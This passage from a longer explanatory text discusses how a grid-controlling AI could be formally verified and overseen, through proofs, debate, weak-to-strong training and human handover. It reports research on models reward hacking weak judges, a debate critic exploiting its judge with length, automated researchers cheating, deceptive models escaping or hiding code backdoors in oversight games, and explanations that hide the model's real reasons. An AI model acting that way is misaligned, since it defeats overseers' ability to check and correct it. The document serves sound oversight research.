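A test shows how a controller behaves in the emergencies that engineers tried, while a proof can cover every situation in a stated region, including those too rare to appear in any random sample. Such a proof would rule out a blind spot like KataGo's within that region. The fourth premise, that a proof covers only what somebody specified, is true. How much this matters depends on which properties engineers can specify and how large a system they can prove them for.

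### Proving a property for every input

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which can have any value from −1 to 1. Its output is

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Each max(0, …) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose safety requires that y never exceed 3. Nobody can check this by trying every input, because there are infinitely many.

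The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest values that each part of the network can reach. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2. So does the second unit's, which means y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both units to reach 2 together, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

Splitting the region at x₂ = 0 solves the problem. When x₂ is between 0 and 1, x₁ + x₂ is at most 2 and x₁ − x₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 3. When x₂ is between −1 and 0, the two limits swap and y is again at most 3. Every input is in one of the two halves, so the claim holds for all of them. Cutting the range of x₂ into four equal parts would lower the bound to 2.5.

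The best current verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, often need fewer splits because they use sloping lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. For any z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) is at most z/2 + 1. Applying this to both units gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The x₂ terms cancel because the sloping bounds preserve the connection between the two units, which the simpler method lost.

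### Why the number of cases can double with each unit

The true maximum of y is 2. One way to prove this is to check every combination of the two units being on (passing a positive number) or off (giving zero). If both are on, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only the first is on, y = x₁ + x₂, and if only the second is on, y = x₁ − x₂. Neither can exceed 2. If both are off, y is 0.

Two units that can each be on or off make four cases. A third unit could be on or off in each of those four, which makes eight, and n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, the maximum is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Splitting the inputs instead has the same problem, because halving the range of each of 1,000 grid measurements would create about 10³⁰¹ regions.

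Verifiers rarely need to examine every combination of on and off units in a ReLU network, because many combinations are impossible and one calculation can rule out a large group of others. But these savings are not guaranteed. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

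### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested the verifier Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system built for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. Engineers had replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units and used five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each, to score five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

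Developers had tested an earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues noted that this could not rule out a fault between the tested points. They checked ten properties, including these five:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 |
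| The advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, under stated conditions | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| The advice is "strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| The advice is never a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer in time | – |
| After "weak left", with a large vertical separation, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violation found | 11.1 hours |

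The violation in the last row confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulation, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was far away and slow. Reluplex found that 35 networks violated it. The networks strongly favoured repeating their previous advice, and the engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The specification had been wrong, and proving that the networks met it would not have made them safer.

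Proving the properties also fell far short of proving that aircraft would not collide. That proof would require a model of how the aircraft move after receiving the advice, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

### What verifiers could do by 2026

An annual competition for neural-network verifiers still includes the ACAS Xu networks, but verifiers now get only 116 seconds for each of 186 checks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a violation in the other 1,082.

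α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition that year contained 3,618 problems, and the networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. Developers of frontier models seldom publish their size, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition and 77 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

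The comparison overstates what the verifiers can do, because the properties to be proved were narrowest for the largest network. That network classifies photographs, and the task is to show that its answer stays the same when somebody slightly alters the pixels of one particular picture. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. Kaulen and colleagues describe two image-classifying transformers that the proposers had cut down to two or three layers for verification. Both had fewer than 80,000 parameters and classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

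One set of problems comes from power grids. Its networks, which have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters, take the demand at each point on a grid and predict the cheapest way to run the power stations. The verifier has to show that four kinds of limit hold, within a tolerance:

- The power entering each point on the network equals the power leaving it.
- No line carries more than it can bear.
- Each generator stays within its range.
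- The voltage stays within its limits.

Each proof covers a single pattern of demand for which a good solution exists, and small changes around it. An operator would learn from it that the network's plan is sound for demand close to that of, say, one Tuesday evening. The grid AI would need proofs for every pattern of demand and for the seconds after a fault, when voltages and frequencies are still changing.

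Verifiers also make mistakes. In 2025, five of the seven competing tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation. That count allows for a small rounding error, because computers round numbers slightly differently and an input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to write out its proof in a form that a separate program can check. This would be useful for vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months by having the AI model Claude write the code.

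### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works, even if they don't trust whoever supplied the answer.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using this difference to control AI systems more capable than people. Even an AI that nobody understands would have to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe. A proof checker small enough for people to inspect thoroughly would verify each step and block the action if any step failed.

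An AI controlling a power grid might propose reconnecting ten lines and attach a proof that the voltage will stay within its limits for any demand in a given range. The proof could be checked without anyone analysing the AI's trillion-parameter network, which addresses the problem of scale. The check would work even if the AI were deceptive, because deception cannot make an invalid step valid. A proof about one action also has much less to cover than a proof about everything the AI might ever do.

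The proposal is weak in emergencies, when the AI may not find a proof in time or there may be no action it can prove safe. A laboratory can respond by doing nothing, but a grid that is losing generation collapses if nobody acts. Engineers would therefore have to prepare a fallback and many of the proofs in advance.

The checker also needs something to check against. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

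- A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. For the grid, this would include the physics of the lines, the behaviour of power stations and the chance of each kind of fault.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model. The guarantee may be absolute or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

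The world model can be incomplete, but Dalrymple and colleagues ask that it include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. A cautious model of the Spanish grid would have accounted for the possibility that power plants would break the rules, as some did in the Iberian blackout.

Cautious assumptions can be expensive, though. Suppose that 500 megawatts of generation could disconnect in a voltage surge if every plant followed the rules, and 5,000 megawatts if any plant might break them. To prove the grid safe under the second assumption, the operator might have to keep ten times as much spare capacity ready every day for an event that may never happen. If the modellers choose a less cautious assumption to save money, the proof becomes easier but covers fewer of the ways plants could behave.

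### Whether anyone can model the world or specify harm

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argued that nobody has an adequate model of the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to a real installation only as far as those symbols match the equipment, the people and the weather. He also argued that nobody can fully specify harm. An AI could hurt people in countless ways, and a proof rules out only those that somebody has defined.

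Omohundro argues, as he and Tegmark had before, that physical, digital and even social systems can be modelled precisely enough to define exact "guardrails" around what an AI may do. On this view, the specification has to define a set of permitted actions and keep the AI within it, but doesn't have to define harm in general. A railway signalling system similarly keeps two trains off the same stretch of track without any theory of human welfare.

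Omohundro is more convincing than Dickson about narrow machines with a few well-understood ways to fail. A railway interlocking, for example, has a short list of states, and engineers have studied collisions for nearly two centuries. Dickson's objections are stronger for the grid AI, whose permitted actions include cutting off electricity to a city. Whether that causes harm depends on who lives there and what else has gone wrong, and a list of allowed switch positions doesn't include this information.

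*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggested that a proof of safety could become irrelevant the next time physicists revise the laws of physics. This is a minor worry for a power grid, because the physics of transmission lines has been settled for over a century. Equipment settings are a bigger worry. On the day Spain lost power, the settings of protective equipment at private solar plants were wrong or unknown.

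### What Rice's theorem rules out

The same work suggests that proving anything interesting about a sufficiently complex system is most likely impossible. People sometimes support this claim with Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.

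No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it ever opens every circuit breaker on the grid. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P ever finishes. An engineer could write a new program that runs P with its outputs disconnected and then opens all the breakers. The new program would open them if and only if P finishes, so checking it would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

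The theorem applies to a general method for all programs, so engineers may still be able to prove things about a particular program. For example, a ReLU network of fixed size finishes after a known number of steps, and checking it case by case always gives an answer eventually, although the time this takes is a difficulty. A checker can also reject every program whose safety it cannot establish, including some that are safe. Engineers then write only programs that the checker will accept.

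Formal verification has worked for conventional software. A programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, used formally verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, in vehicles including a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Their designers kept them small and structured them to make a proof possible, which is very different from training a neural network first and looking for a proof afterwards.

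A general-purpose AI that writes and runs its own code is closer to the arbitrary programs covered by Rice's theorem. No checker could sort all the code it might write into safe and unsafe, but operators could refuse to run any code without a valid proof of safety.

### ARIA's change of direction

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author on the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. The plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

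In November 2025, the programme cancelled its competition for a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It is due to end in 2027.

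The first target of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is now cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a test case was a formally verified firewall, a program that decides which messages may pass between two computers. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent many of their signals over dedicated wires but now send them over the internet, where attackers can reach them. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects on proofs for widely used software and hardware, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

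A verified firewall would protect a control room, but verifying the firewall would prove nothing about an AI inside the room. Choosing a firewall fits what proof has achieved so far, because a firewall is small and engineers can state its rules exactly. Ammann still lists balancing the energy grid as a possible application, but she acknowledges that it may not be possible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a grid stable.

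Ammann's alternative is a neural certificate. A ball rolling in a bowl with friction keeps losing energy, so we know it must come to rest at the bottom without calculating its exact path. A certificate for a controller is a formula whose value corresponds to the ball's energy. If the value falls at every step from every starting point in a region, the system settles into a safe state. One AI can learn the formula by trial and error, and a verifier then only has to check that the value always falls.

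Two sets of competition problems test this idea. In one, a network with 275 parameters steers a simplified drone whose state takes six numbers to describe. In the other, each system's state takes between two and six numbers. A national grid's state takes thousands, so certificates are promising but have not yet been demonstrated at anything like the necessary size.

### Proving a probability instead of absolute safety

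He et al., whose work on simulation errors appeared in "Searching for rare failures in simulation", argue that AI systems that operate machinery in complicated surroundings should aim for "provable probabilistic safety". This means proving that the remaining risk is below a stated threshold, then lowering the threshold as the system improves. They consider absolute proof the wrong goal because proving that such a system is safe in every scenario takes too much computing and forces engineers to make very cautious assumptions. Society already accepts thresholds of this kind, such as the one they cite for aircraft of one failure in a billion flight hours.

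The grid AI's target is a probability, so it suits this approach. A verifier could also combine proof with testing. Suppose it proved that the AI never causes a blackout in regions that contain 99.5 per cent of severe emergencies. The AI could then fail in up to a fifth of the remaining 0.5 per cent (0.001/0.005) and stay within its limit of one failure in 1,000. By the zero-failure rule, 14 tests drawn from that remainder, all without a failure, would support the claim that the AI meets this limit with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 2,995 for testing alone. On a hardware rig that takes three hours per emergency, this would cut the testing time from about a year to 42 hours.

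| Share of severe emergencies covered by the proof | Failure rate allowed in the rest | Clean tests needed from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 90 per cent | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 99 per cent | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 99.5 per cent | 1 in 5 | 14 |

The saving depends on the percentages in the first column, which come from the engineers' estimate of how often each kind of emergency occurs. If novel emergencies make up 6 per cent of the total, as in the illustration in "Emergencies that nobody modelled", no proof can cover more than 94 per cent, and nobody can draw test cases from the remaining 6 per cent, which matters most. The proof is valid for the model's probabilities, but engineers still need evidence that these match the real ones.

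### Which requirements of a grid engineers can state exactly

Many of the grid AI's duties are easy to express mathematically. The following could all be part of a specification today, though each leaves something out.

| Exact requirement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The frequency stays between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz after any fault on a list | Faults missing from the list |
| Spare generation is at least as large as the biggest power station | The loss of two stations at once, or spare stations that fail to start |
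| The AI never sends power to a line that has a maintenance lock | A repair crew on a line that somebody forgot to lock |
| No line exceeds its rated current for longer than ten minutes | Trees, and emergencies in which overloading the line is the lesser harm |

The final entry shows that a proven limit can cause harm. In a crisis, the only way to keep a city supplied might be to overload one power line for fifteen minutes, with a small risk of ruining it. Experienced operators might well take that risk, but an AI proven never to overload a line for more than ten minutes would have to cut off the city.

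The main safety target is harder to put into a formula than any of these limits because it excludes blackouts that would have happened under any controller. A verifier would therefore have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This baseline is sensible for most AI systems, but on a failing grid almost any response is better than none, so a poor controller could pass.

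Fair load-shedding is hard to specify for a different reason, which is that fairness can mean several things. Suppose a shortage means that one of two districts must be without power at any given moment over the next four hours. The first has 100,000 residents. The second has 20,000, many of whom depend on electric medical equipment at home. If fairness means equal time, each district loses power for two hours. If it means the fewest person-hours without power, the second district loses power for all four. If it means protecting the most vulnerable, the first district loses power for all four. A programmer can write each rule exactly, and a verifier could prove that the AI follows it, but no proof can show which rule is fair. Ammann treats this as a question for the people affected, and the programme has sought social scientists to work on how such groups could agree on acceptable risks.

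Even a rule everyone accepted could fail in an unforeseen crisis. An operator and the public might agree on a list of hospitals, pumping stations and care homes that must be the last to lose power. If a flood then drives 5,000 people into a sports hall not on the list, the AI can cut off the hall's heating and still satisfy its specification.

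## Judging decisions that experts cannot follow

When no specification determines whether the grid AI acted well, engineers have to judge the decision itself. People can often check an answer they could never have found, so the pessimist's fifth premise, that people cannot judge superhuman decisions, is true of only some decisions.

### When the AI and the experts disagree

In a simulated emergency, two large power stations fail within a minute. Experienced control engineers would cut off power to 500,000 people near the failed stations. The AI instead disconnects a healthy region at the other end of the country, where two million people live and supply matches demand. The grid survives, and the engineers must grade the AI's decision as right or wrong.

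To judge decisions that experts cannot follow, engineers and regulators need a test oracle, which is a way to determine whether a decision was correct. The two obvious oracles both have problems. Comparing the AI's decisions with the experts' would fail the AI whenever it found a better response than theirs. An AI that saved a power grid by cutting off some customers would pass a test based only on the outcome, even though the experts' plan might also have saved the grid and left 1.5 million more people with power.

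The engineers could simulate each plan 1,000 times from the moment of the decision, with different random events each time. Suppose 4 of the AI's simulations end in a national blackout, compared with 30 of the experts'. If a planned cut lasts three hours and a national blackout leaves 50 million people without power for ten, the AI's plan causes about 8 million person-hours without power on average and the experts' plan about 16.5 million. This suggests the AI was right, unless the true risk of a blackout under the experts' plan was below 1.3 per cent instead of the simulated 3 per cent. Simulators are least reliable about how a collapsing grid behaves, so the engineers have to decide how far they trust the simulator before they can settle who was right.

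A few wrong judgements can change the result of the test. If the AI departs from expert opinion in 5 per cent of 3,000 emergencies, engineers have 150 disputes to settle. If they wrongly pass the AI in three of them, the record shows no failures and supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³. The correct record, with three failures, would support a pfd no better than about 2.6 × 10⁻³.

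Experts' surprise at a decision is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. In 2016, professional commentators thought that the Go program AlphaGo had made a mistake with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, but the move helped it win. A program's own assessment can also be wrong, as when KataGo rated its moves as sound until it lost its ring of stones. Go players find out within hours whether the experts or the program was right, and they can replay the position as often as they like, but a power grid has only one severe emergency a decade in which to test an AI's decisions.

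Software testers have long had a version of this problem. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if nobody could practically decide whether its output was correct. Testers can partly work around this by comparing the program's answers to related questions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest repeating a decision about a person with a different race or gender and comparing the results. On the grid, engineers could rename the districts, which should not change the AI's decision, or add spare generation, which should not make it cut off more people. If either change had the wrong effect, engineers would know the AI had made a mistake even if they didn't know the right answer. But an AI could pass all these tests and still disconnect the wrong region.

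### Decisions that are hard to find but easy to check

After a storm, the AI might propose switching five lines in a particular order. A grid with 1,000 lines has about 10¹⁵ such plans. To check whether one would overload any line, an engineer solves the power-flow equations, which relate the voltages across the network to the power entering it, leaving it and flowing along each line. The engineer then applies the N-1 rule after each of the five steps, solving the equations again with each line removed in turn.

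That makes about 5,000 calculations. At a tenth of a second each, they take about eight minutes on one computer or five seconds on a hundred. Checking every possible plan on the same hundred computers would take more than 150 million years. As with a proof, the engineer doesn't need to understand the AI's search to check its result. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this approach to AI-generated plans, schedules and software, provided that people built and verified the checking tool by conventional means.

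They also note that a design can be too original for the tool to assess, as a lopsided aeroplane might be for an aerodynamic simulator. For example, the grid AI might stop a voltage swing by making thousands of household batteries charge and discharge in opposition to it. An ordinary power-flow calculation describes a steady grid, so it could not show whether this would work.

For other decisions, no reliable method of analysis exists. Engineers can use power-flow equations to confirm that no line is overloaded after the AI disconnects a healthy region, but whether the AI should have disconnected it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The AI might also cut power to a city tonight to save water behind a dam because it forecasts a 20 per cent chance of a second storm tomorrow. That decision could be right even if the storm never comes. Engineers can check many such forecasts together,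 since about 20 of every 100 events given a 20 per cent chance should happen. This works for ordinary weather, but severe emergencies are too rare for engineers to check forecasts about them this way.

Even a well-defined technical claim can be hard to confirm. To confirm that a power grid's operating plan survives any two faults, engineers must test every possible pair. But if someone finds a pair that the plan does not survive, they can prove it with a single simulation. Debate, a method for helping weak judges assess claims, relies on a flaw being easier to demonstrate than to rule out.

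### Debate and decomposition

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which studies how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. For a power grid, one model might defend the AI's plan and the other might name a fault that would defeat it. The first describes how the AI would respond to that fault, the second names another fault, and so on. The judge then has to check only one sequence of faults and responses.

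In theory, debate lets a weak judge settle very hard questions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* explains that the original 2018 argument concerned a judge who can do only quick calculations. If the debaters play perfectly and the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, this judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE. A computer could solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, although it might take impossibly long.

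Debate often relies on decomposition, or splitting a claim into smaller claims until each is simple enough to judge. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calculates that if each claim splits into q subclaims and this happens d times, there are qᵈ claims to check at the bottom level. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, that is a million. In a debate, the opponent picks the subclaim it considers false at each level, so the judge follows one path of six steps.

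The method breaks down if the opponent cannot find the false subclaim. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so difficult that both sides know there is a flaw somewhere and neither can locate it. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in early experiments without anyone planning it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a different set of rules:

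1. A prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. An estimator assigns each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim.

If the prover has hidden a flaw that even it cannot find, the estimator can assign low probabilities to many subclaims, and the prover cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is wrong.

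An honest prover wins under these rules only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not overturn the conclusion. For example, a plan might be safe only if 1,000 independent subclaims are all true. If each subclaim has a 99.99 per cent chance of being true, the plan has about a 90 per cent chance of being safe. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance, the plan's chance falls to about 37 per cent, and few judges could tell a 99.99 per cent chance from a 99.9 per cent one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

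Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe rejecting unstable arguments as erring on the side of safety. That is reasonable when the debate is used to train the AI, because rejecting a correct argument only denies the AI a reward. But during a grid emergency, rejecting a correct plan could cause a blackout.

### What experiments with weaker judges have found

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an opponent. They rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven. From the results, they estimated how often the overseer would succeed against a model 400 points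 stronger.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7 per cent (guessing gives 50) |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5 per cent |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0 per cent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a narrated scenario | 9.4 per cent |

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check must succeed, so if each of three checks succeeds 80 per cent of the time, all three succeed only 51 per cent of the time. The success rates fall further as the capability gap widens.

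The games are much simpler than supervising a grid, and the opponents had been instructed to deceive. An honest grid AI would be easier to oversee. But the oracle for the grid test has to be right about nearly all of the 150 disputed decisions, and none of these overseers was close to that accurate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from five experiments with 507 people in total, though they don't close this gap. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, accuracy did not improve. Weighted voting among several judges did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8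 to 65.3 per cent. The starting figures are low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief, but 57.6 per cent is still not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Skilful rhetoric can also win a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on an early impression. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may mislead people less.

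A judge who checks the arguments does better than one who only weighs them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped the judge in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Further rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference.

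Debate can also help in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its score rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher. But the critic learned to exploit the judge by writing at great length, and won almost every debate until the researchers limited its word count.

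Researchers could tell that debate had helped in mathematics and programming because they could look up or test the answers. There may be no such answer for the decision to disconnect a healthy region. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these oversight methods in production.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) derives guarantees for people who check claims themselves. The guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are 10 and 5 per cent, a false claim gets through one check at most 15 per cent of the time and through four independent checks at most about once in 2,000 times. That would be good enough for the grid AI's limit, but the four checks are not independent if the same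 tired engineer does them all or if they all use the same inaccurate grid model.

### Training on a weaker teacher's answers

Engineers could also train a strong model on a weaker model's judgements and hope that it learns the task without copying the mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the original 2023 finding by Burns and colleagues that a model at the level of GPT-4, trained only on the answers of a model at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the difference in performance between them. However, training on more of the weaker model's answers can make the strong model worse, and with enough of them it loses its advantage over the weaker model.

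Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* measures success by how much of the gap between the teacher's performance and the student's full ability the student closes. The score runs from 0, when the student does no better than its teacher, to 1, when it reaches its full ability. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better training methods and outscored human researchers. Anthropic reported that the copies also found ways to cheat that the company had not anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production.

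Distribution shift may be a bigger obstacle than a weak teacher. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) uses a weak teacher to train models to judge which answers people prefer, then tests them on an unfamiliar kind of question. Models trained with the simplest form of weak supervision were only 1.15 points less accurate than models trained on correct labels from the same source. With the paper's best method, the difference was 0.23 points, and much of the remaining gap came from the change of subject. An AI that learned from human engineers might therefore surpass them in familiar emergencies but still be unreliable in novel ones.

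### Whether an explanation gives the real reason

Suppose the AI says it disconnected the healthy region because the power stations there were about to shut down and cause the rest of the grid to fail. If the engineers can confirm this from the stations' settings, they have good grounds to accept the decision. The evidence supports the action whether or not this was the AI's real reason.

The real reason for a decision matters if engineers want to predict what the AI will do next time. Language models' explanations are weak evidence of their real reasons. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer,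 Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models' explanations may be more accurate, but a regulator would need measurements for the specific model used in the control room.

Interpretability research examines the calculations inside a model instead of relying on the model's explanation of them. In another 2025 study, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

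Researchers can test such a finding by changing the internal signal and seeing whether the answer changes as predicted. This test gives much better evidence of a cause than a written explanation does. Engineers could use it to check whether the grid AI responds to falling frequency or to some accidental feature of the simulator. But the Anthropic team said its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and revealed only part of the mechanism even in those cases. Knowing why the AI acted also does not show that the action was right.

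An explanation also has to correct whatever the operator has misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the 1989 crash at Kegworth in England, in which pilots smelled smoke and shut down the wrong engine. They assumed the smoke came from the right engine, as it would have on earlier versions of the aircraft. Several instruments correctly showed a problem with the left engine, but the pilots did not change their minds. An AI that only described its own reasoning might have made no difference. It would have needed to detect their mistake and direct their attention to those instruments.

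### Taking over in an emergency

An engineer who supervises the AI in operation has far less time than one who marks a test. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this role is difficult. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't practise, and they cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens. The operator must then handle the hardest cases with little practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

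She also anticipated the problem of judging superhuman decisions. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, a person has no sound basis for choosing which to accept.

Air France flight 447 shows how quickly a handover from autopilot to pilots can go wrong. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilot had raised the nose and the aircraft was losing lift. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The captain, who had been resting, returned about 50 seconds later to find the aircraft falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the handover, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the crew never recognised the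 stall, and that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A grid can collapse much faster than that. In Spain, the final cascade took 27 seconds. An engineer who had been watching the AI without following its reasoning would need to get a feel for the state of the grid in less than half a minute.

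More time helps only if people know that something is wrong. In August 2003, an Ohio utility's alarm software failed nearly two hours before the final cascade of a blackout that hit the north-eastern United States and Canada. The utility's operators lost several major lines, some of which had sagged into trees, without realising how serious the situation was. The final cascade then took a few minutes.

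Manheim and Homewood warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that a person who merely approves a computer's decisions can provide a "veneer of human oversight". They accept that human supervision can work if designers plan for it and give a substantive argument that it will work. Engineers set limits in advance for systems that act too quickly for a person to supervise, such as the fuel injectors in an engine.

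### What a veto is worth

Experiments suggest that giving people a veto over an AI does not always make it safer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses came mainly from tasks that involved a decision. Working together tended to improve on both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

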